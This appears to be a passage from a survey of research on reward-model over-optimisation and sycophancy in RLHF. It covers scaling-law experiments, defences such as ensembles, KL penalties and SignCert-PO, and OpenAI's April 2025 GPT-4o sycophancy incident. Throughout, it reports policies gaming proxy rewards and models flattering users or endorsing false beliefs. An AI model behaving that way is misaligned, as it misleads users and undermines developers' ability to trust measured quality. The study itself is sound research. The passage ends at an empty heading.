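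In an RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold standard and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy's gold score was 16.4, and optimising without a penalty reduced it to 9.2. With the best setting of each penalty, the gold score was 16.8 for KL and 16.9 for chi-squared. The difference between the penalties is small compared with the variation between KL runs, so the experiment is better evidence for using a penalty than for replacing KL with chi-squared. They also used the gold model to find the best settings, which developers can't do when the true reward is unknown. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against every proxy that correlates strongly enough with the true reward.

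### Accurate reward models and poor policies

Developers usually test a reward model by how often it picks the response that annotators preferred. High accuracy on this test doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose annotators in the example with the hack always choose the better response. The reward model would match their choices on 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the base policy, because it errs only when the rare hack appears. A policy that maximised the reward model's score would still give the worst response every time.

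*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes the same problem in simulators used to train AI agents. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still have one error that a policy learns to exploit repeatedly. The trained policy's performance depends on the cases it has learned to reach, which can differ from the test cases used to measure average accuracy.

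Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. They compared the improvement from optimising a proxy with that from optimising the gold model directly.

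More accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. For reinforcement learning, accuracy best predicted policy quality when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, probably because the trained policy wrote more responses near the top of the range. Wen and colleagues also got better predictions by testing several responses to each prompt.

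Their reward models differed mainly because of random label errors. Real reward models also share biases, such as a preference for confident answers, and a test based on annotators' choices would count those biases as correct.

### Whether preference training must fail

These theorems don't show that preference training must fail, even though every reward model is imperfect and nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable. A proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", although they also conclude that learned rewards can't be safely optimised and that developers should validate the resulting policy before using it.

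The result on omitted attributes predicts a loss only if the system pursues a fixed proxy to its limit. In practice, developers stop much earlier. DeepSeek, for example, used preference rewards only towards the end of a reinforcement learning stage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that, for any amount of information, some proxy makes things better than they are now if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

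Stopping early is a good answer to the claim that failure is inevitable, but developers have to decide when to stop. In the table with the hack, the average score rises in every row, including those where quality collapses, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. A setting that was safe for one policy may also be too weak for a more capable one that finds high-scoring responses faster. Developers therefore need evidence of quality that doesn't come from the reward model, such as new human judgements or answers they can check. New judgements will help only if people can recognise the hack.

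## Measurements of reward model over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when a reward model's score keeps rising but the quality of the responses starts to fall. Researchers at OpenAI observed this in 2020 when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had human annotators judge the summaries.

### Human ratings of summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of posts, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning to produce summaries that it scored highly. They defined quality as how faithfully a short summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary, and they trained their annotators closely on this standard. The annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

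Preference training worked well. In 61% of comparisons, annotators preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the summaries people had written of their own posts. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, annotators still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

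The researchers then tested how far they could optimise against the reward model. They trained policies against an earlier version of it, each with a different KL penalty, and asked annotators to compare the policies' summaries with the human ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the annotators' ratings fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences.

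People judged these summaries, so the result is direct evidence that the third premise can fail. But it comes from a single task and an early reward model, and ROUGE, the automatic measure developers had used before, was a worse proxy. ROUGE scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to pick the best of n summaries, quality peaked sooner and much lower than with their reward models.

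### A reward model in place of the annotators

Tracing the whole curve takes a great many judgements, because researchers have to compare many policies that differ only slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost by replacing the annotators with a model:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward model, whose score counts as the truth.
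2. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10,000 for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
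5. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model, which had played no part in the optimisation.

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two simple curves describe the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain is

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

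The number a sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors later lower it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

Suppose that for best-of-n, a is 1 and b is 0.25. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which is zero when d = a/2b = 2. At that point the gain is a²/4b = 1, or one standard deviation of the gold score. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log(n) − (n−1)/n, shows how many responses this takes:

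| Responses drawn | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Drawing six responses achieves three quarters of the possible gain, while drawing 60,000 achieves less. A better reward model that halves b doubles the peak gain to 2, but reaching that peak would take 24 million responses. A developer who uses best-of-n with a good reward model and about a hundred responses would therefore stop well short of the peak.

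Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Its gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the decline afterwards is slower because log d grows more slowly than d. The slower decline doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because it needs much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. A given distance therefore means less optimisation. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores looked similar, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher.

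The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 responses, then drew 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold score. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at the start, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall in the gold score. As the earlier example showed, they make the proxy overstate the improvement but never make quality decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy starts producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

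### What moves the peak

As the proxy reward model grew, b fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with size, which suggests that a larger reward model mainly delays the decline in the gold score.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't change the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

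Surprisingly, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is only mildly reassuring, because the experiment covered just two sizes, both small by current standards.

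Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data more carefully. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score each could reach with best-of-n, drawing up to 8,192 responses.

The peak gain rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that fit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 11% less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

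Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, with a third of the gold model's preferences reversed. The same pattern held, though the fit was slightly looser. This supports the view that random annotator errors slow learning without changing what the reward model learns, at least when the errors are independent.

They also derived a rule for how far to optimise. Under simplified assumptions, including normally distributed quality, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify raising the limit on KL divergence by about 2.3 at most. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

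A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain rises by b × d × log k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 5, one round gains about 1.0 and four rounds gain a total of about 4.4. This estimate is almost certainly too optimistic, because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers didn't run the experiment.

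### Direct preference optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model, decline in much the same way as models trained against one. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the human ones.

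For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, the models often peaked after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these results don't favour either formula.

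The likely reason is that comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. DPO training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but it can lower both. Suppose each starts at 10%, and training reduces the preferred response to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the other, which satisfies the objective, but 14.5% of the probability has moved to other responses that may never have appeared in a comparison. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the probability of preferred summaries fell during training. As it fell, the model's summaries first improved and then got worse.

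Adding a length penalty to DPO did not prevent the decline and may have made it sharper. A developer could not have spotted the decline from the usual training statistics either. Among models of the same size, the policy's win rate had no clear relationship with how accurately its implied scores predicted the human choices.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest defence is to stop training before the peak. A developer can save the policy at several points during training, ask annotators to compare the saved versions, and keep the best one. This needs far fewer judgements than tracing the whole curve. It fails if the annotators prefer the worse version, and can only find the best policy from that training run.

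A KL penalty is meant to steer training towards better policies at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, as well as to limit that divergence. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

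The penalty can still help. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a penalty left the policy much worse than the base policy, and a well-chosen penalty prevented this. Both findings make sense if the penalty mainly keeps a long training run from going past the peak.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why a weak penalty dangerously magnifies errors in the reward model's scores. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.3, the error makes that response 1.35 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored responses, when β is 1, and 20 times as likely when β is 0.1. The gap between training on the proxy and training on the true reward therefore grows exponentially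 as the penalty weakens.

They also computed the highest reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while DPO and two forms of reinforcement learning fell well short. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning moves the policy a long way for each unit of improvement, and much of that movement apparently does not increase the reward.

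### Ensembles and uncertainty

Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If one model overrates a strange response by accident, the others may not. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, with different random seeds, and then turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models predicted annotators' choices about equally well, but they gave different scores to the responses of a policy optimised against one of them. The scores differed most between reward models built from different copies of T5.

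The researchers compared single reward models with ensembles of five, using best-of-n to select Reddit summaries. A larger reward model judged whether each selected summary was better than one from the base policy:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one copy of T5 | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from different copies of T5 | 90.0% |

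Reinforcement learning produced over-optimisation more often. The larger model's score fell most often for policies trained on a single reward model, and least often for those trained on an ensemble built from different copies.

The ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all five members shared. In the helpful assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses used a particular list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy in news summaries, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it less opportunity to make errors.

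Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if the errors of the reward models average out to zero, training on a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward. They also proved that adding more models doesn't remove an error the models share. Similarly, pooling annotators' votes doesn't remove an error the annotators share.

Some methods also treat disagreement between reward models as a measure of uncertainty and subtract a penalty from the score when it occurs. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between this and a plain average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports large reductions in reward hacking from a related method, but only in grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. None of these methods can detect an error when every reward model is confident and wrong.

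### Correcting the reward model's features

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of features, with positive and negative weights that can combine in obscure ways. Theirs builds the score as

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

where θ measures how strongly each factor is present in a response and φ is the weight of that factor across all responses. None of these numbers can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The model also learns a probability distribution for each number instead of a single value, so that it can represent uncertainty. The hope is that a factor such as length will end up with almost no weight, because it doesn't explain people's choices consistently.

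This appears to reduce the length bias. In a test where the wrong responses were deliberately longer and better formatted than the right ones, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the researchers' model. Their model also performed better with wrong labels and small datasets. With 40,000 training comparisons, it predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary model.

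The evidence that it leads to better policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train two versions of Llama 3 and tested each on eight benchmarks. A plain average of the listed scores rises from 67.5% to 75.0% for one model and from 62.1% to 62.3% for the other. The paper reports larger gains because the averages it gives for the starting models are lower than those calculated from the listed scores.

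Nearly all of the first model's improvement came from two tests. Its score on trivia questions rose from 33% to 72%, probably because it presented its answers differently, since preference training is unlikely to teach a model that many facts. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell slightly.

Two experts also compared 50 pairs of responses. They preferred the trained model's response 51% of the time and the starting model's 31% of the time, with the rest tied. This suggests that training helped, but it can't show that the new design was the reason, because the comparison didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

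### Discounting fragile scores

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed how the policy learns from the reward model rather than the reward model itself. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The reward model's worst errors are therefore those that put a response on the wrong side of the average.

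Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily this could happen. For each response it calculates

radius = |score − group average| / distance from the group's average features

The features are the numbers from which the reward model's last layer computes the score. The radius is the smallest change to that layer's weights that would move the response to the other side of the average. The method multiplies the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is a threshold.

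Suppose two responses both score 0.6 above the average, with ε at 0.1. The first has fairly typical features, at a distance of 2, so its radius is 0.3 and its influence is multiplied by 0.67. The second has unusual features, at a distance of 10, so its radius is 0.06 and its multiplier is −0.67. Training therefore makes the second response less likely, because the method treats a high score for an unusual response as suspect.

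The researchers compared this with several other defences. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO trains the policy against a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model preferred the policy's responses to reference responses. Pythia and Qwen are open language models:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | General requests, Qwen 1.5B |
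|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

On general requests, standard reinforcement learning left the policy worse than before training. SignCert-PO prevented this and did best in two of the three columns. But on Qwen's summaries it did no better than standard training, and BSPO did much better than both. Each reward model in the ensemble was smaller, to keep the total size comparable, but using larger ones did not improve the ensemble's result on Pythia's summaries.

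In the Pythia experiment, SignCert-PO also beat early stopping. Standard training reached its best gold score at a KL divergence of about 100, but its policy at that point was still worse than SignCert-PO's final policy. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because its gold score also collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, and a developer without a gold model would have to choose them less accurately. The radius also can't be used to detect errors that the reward model has learned strongly. If annotators' choices have trained the reward model to strongly favour lists, a list will score far above the average and could have a large radius, so training would treat its score as reliable.

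### The limits of a gold reward model

Most of these experiments used a model to measure response quality. This makes it possible to measure the curves, but it limits the conclusions they support in several ways.

The gold model predicts human preferences only roughly. Gao and colleagues took theirs from the InstructGPT project, whose reward models predicted annotators' choices about 70% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a newer gold model that reached 75.2%. Because annotators often disagree, no model could score much higher on some of these datasets. But even a small systematic error could matter once a policy has moved far from the base policy, where the gold model is also scoring responses unlike any it was trained on. The shape of the curve after the peak is therefore less certain than the formula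 makes it appear. The human ratings from 2020 are the best evidence that the decline is real.

The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes, which would hide some of the over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they used two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 detected more cases in which further reinforcement learning made responses worse.

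A more basic limitation is that a gold reward model approximates people's preferences, not correctness or later benefit. Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If annotators reward confident errors, a gold model trained on their choices will too, and a policy that becomes more confidently wrong will appear to improve.

One of their examples shows the difference. They asked the policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, the proxy scored "A sponge", the standard answer, highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a muddled description of a tornado highest, and the gold model gave it −0.34. These experiments measure over-optimisation by this kind of drop in gold score. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles highest,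 and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge.

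## How training amplifies agreement with the user

A policy can get worse while the reward model's score and human approval both keep rising. If annotators slightly prefer responses that share the user's beliefs, a reward model that reproduces their judgements perfectly will have the same bias, and optimisation can amplify it into strong sycophancy.

### Agreement in early preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement with the user in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its assistant. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and how closely they matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the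 choices in held-out pairs, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response won, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose agreement 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was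 severe because the researchers had used a similar reward model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

Optimisation had mixed effects on agreement with the user. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it. A small bias in the comparisons apparently doesn't determine whether training will make a model agree with users more or less.

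### From a mild preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β to work out what determines whether training amplifies agreement with the user. Let s = 1/β be the strength of optimisation and r the reward. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z be the average of e^(sr) over the base policy's responses.

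1. The trained policy gives response y with probability π₀(y) · e^(s·r(y)) / Z.
2. Its rate of agreement is therefore the base policy's average of A · e^(sr), divided by Z.
3. Subtracting the base policy's own rate of agreement leaves [average of A · e^(sr) − (average of A) · Z] / Z.

The part in square brackets is the covariance between A and e^(sr), so

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(sr)) / Z

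A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training increases agreement if agreeing responses are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly, and reduces it if they are under-represented.

For a numerical case, let p be the share of base responses that agree with the false belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of e^(sr) among agreeing and correcting responses. The trained policy's rate of agreement is then

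p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Suppose 30% of base responses agree and annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 62% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model this is a reward gap of 0.5, so let every agreeing response score 0.5 and every correcting response score 0. At strength 1, m₁ is e^0.5 = 1.65 and m₀ is 1, and agreement rises to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.7) = 41%. The last column of the table shows the result if annotators have an equally mild preference for correction:

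| Strength s | Agreement, if 62% prefer agreement | Agreement, if 62% prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

The reward model in this example makes no errors. More comparisons, a larger reward model or an ensemble would only reproduce the 62% more exactly. Human evaluation wouldn't expose the problem either, because the same annotators would prefer the policy at strength 4 to the base policy about 56% of the time. A stronger KL penalty would limit the rise in agreement, but it would also limit every intended improvement.

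A base policy that rarely agrees with false beliefs has some protection. If it agrees with them 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise the rate to only 7% at strength 4, but to 60% at strength 10. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively removes the amplification, but that holds only for moderate optimisation.

When scores vary within each group, whether optimisation raises or lowers agreement can depend on its strength. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while a tenth of the corrections are outstanding and score 3, and the rest score 0. Agreeing responses have the higher average, so light optimisation, at strength 0.5, raises agreement from 30% to 34%. At strength 2, outstanding corrections make up most responses, and agreement falls to 7%. This may partly explain the mixed results with Claude 2, although nobody has checked.

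The reward gap comes from comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' choices, the average gap equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the gap is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They didn't test this, but it would apply to all user feedback.

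### Tests with open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking whether unused muscle can become fat and tentatively adding that it probably can. In others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

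For each prompt, a language model was instructed to write 64 responses supporting the user's belief and 64 correcting it. Three open reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The supportive responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models despite their difference in size.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-n to responses from a different model. As n grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

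The best-of-n result is less surprising because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. It does show that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The gaps may partly reflect style, because a model told to support the user probably writes in a warmer, more assertive tone, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. The tests also began with finished reward models, so they can't show how much of each gap came from the annotators.

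On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward models scored correction above agreement, and optimising against them made the policy more truthful. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could see sycophancy fall while it grew on the prompts where the reward models scored agreement higher.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from raising the rate of agreement is

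λ = (1/s) · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the example with a gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 at every strength, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy, the resulting one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. It keeps whatever training taught about the relative merits of two corrections, for example. But it returns agreement only to 30%, the level before preference training.

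The researchers derived this penalty without testing it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-n then selected less sycophantic responses.

The practical difficulty is detecting agreement. The detector could be a language model acting as a judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the policy's internal activations. It also has to distinguish false beliefs from true ones, since otherwise it would penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. Agreement is also often tacit. If a user asks whether their chest tightness is stress, the model might only give advice on managing stress, without ever saying that stress is the cause.

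Suppose that 20% of base responses agree openly, 10% agree tacitly and 70% correct the user, and that the detector catches only open agreement. With the same gap and penalty at strength 4, open agreement falls to 12%, but tacit agreement rises to 45%. The detector would show a decrease in agreement even though total agreement had risen from 30% to 57%. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against any practical detector risks exploiting its systematic errors in this way.

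### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The failed GPT-4o update shows how such a bias can reach users despite extensive testing. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new model flattered people, and OpenAI also described it as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

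OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which had produced responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, it blamed a combination of changes, including separate improvements to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought each might have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

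OpenAI said the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. The changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which OpenAI believed "had been holding sycophancy in check."

A made-up example shows why a moderate change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a false belief 0.3 lower than correcting it, and user feedback scores agreeing 0.5 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, agreeing scores 0.14 lower overall, and training at strength 4 reduces agreement from 30% to 20%. With equal weights, agreeing scores 0.10 higher, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 39%. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. Neither account reports a test that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs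 data is unknown.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small share of users who got the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. These tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval. The annotators in the earlier example had the same weakness, since they would prefer the more sycophantic policy.

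Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

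Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early and comment on them. It also committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training.

OpenAI later used a method related to the agreement penalty. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the GPT-5 system card, quotes the company as saying that it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* claims "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy.

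### Rates of sycophancy in 2026

GPT-5's degree of improvement depends on the test. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that it remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice for emotional validation, reluctance to give direct guidance and uncritical acceptance of the user's account of a situation. Gemini ranks as the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which measures whether a model changes its answer after a user disputes it.

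Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with checkable claims, while only one covered subtle deference to a user's supposed abilities. In their survey of 106 experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, compares models from different companies. It counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages to elicit such agreement, using tactics such as flattery, hostility and appeals to authority. A language model graded the responses, and its verdict matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 examples.

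The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus as well as older models such as GPT-4o mini. Some Claude models had rates close to zero. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The test messages were designed to cause trouble, so ordinary conversations would presumably produce lower rates. The lowest rates still show that developers can train a capable assistant that almost never fails this test.

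### How strongly human judgements favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also re-examined whether annotators prefer responses that agree with the user. They graded how agreeable responses were in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment. In Anthropic's data, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

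In many cases the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement.

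That conclusion describes the data fairly, but small margins can still matter after optimisation. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons, excluding pairs in which both were equally agreeable. This corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. If the same gap applied to false beliefs, training at strength 4 would raise agreement from 30% to 64%. A reward model might also learn to reward agreement in general from cases where the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility, but they didn't train any models on the data.

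### Sycophancy before preference training

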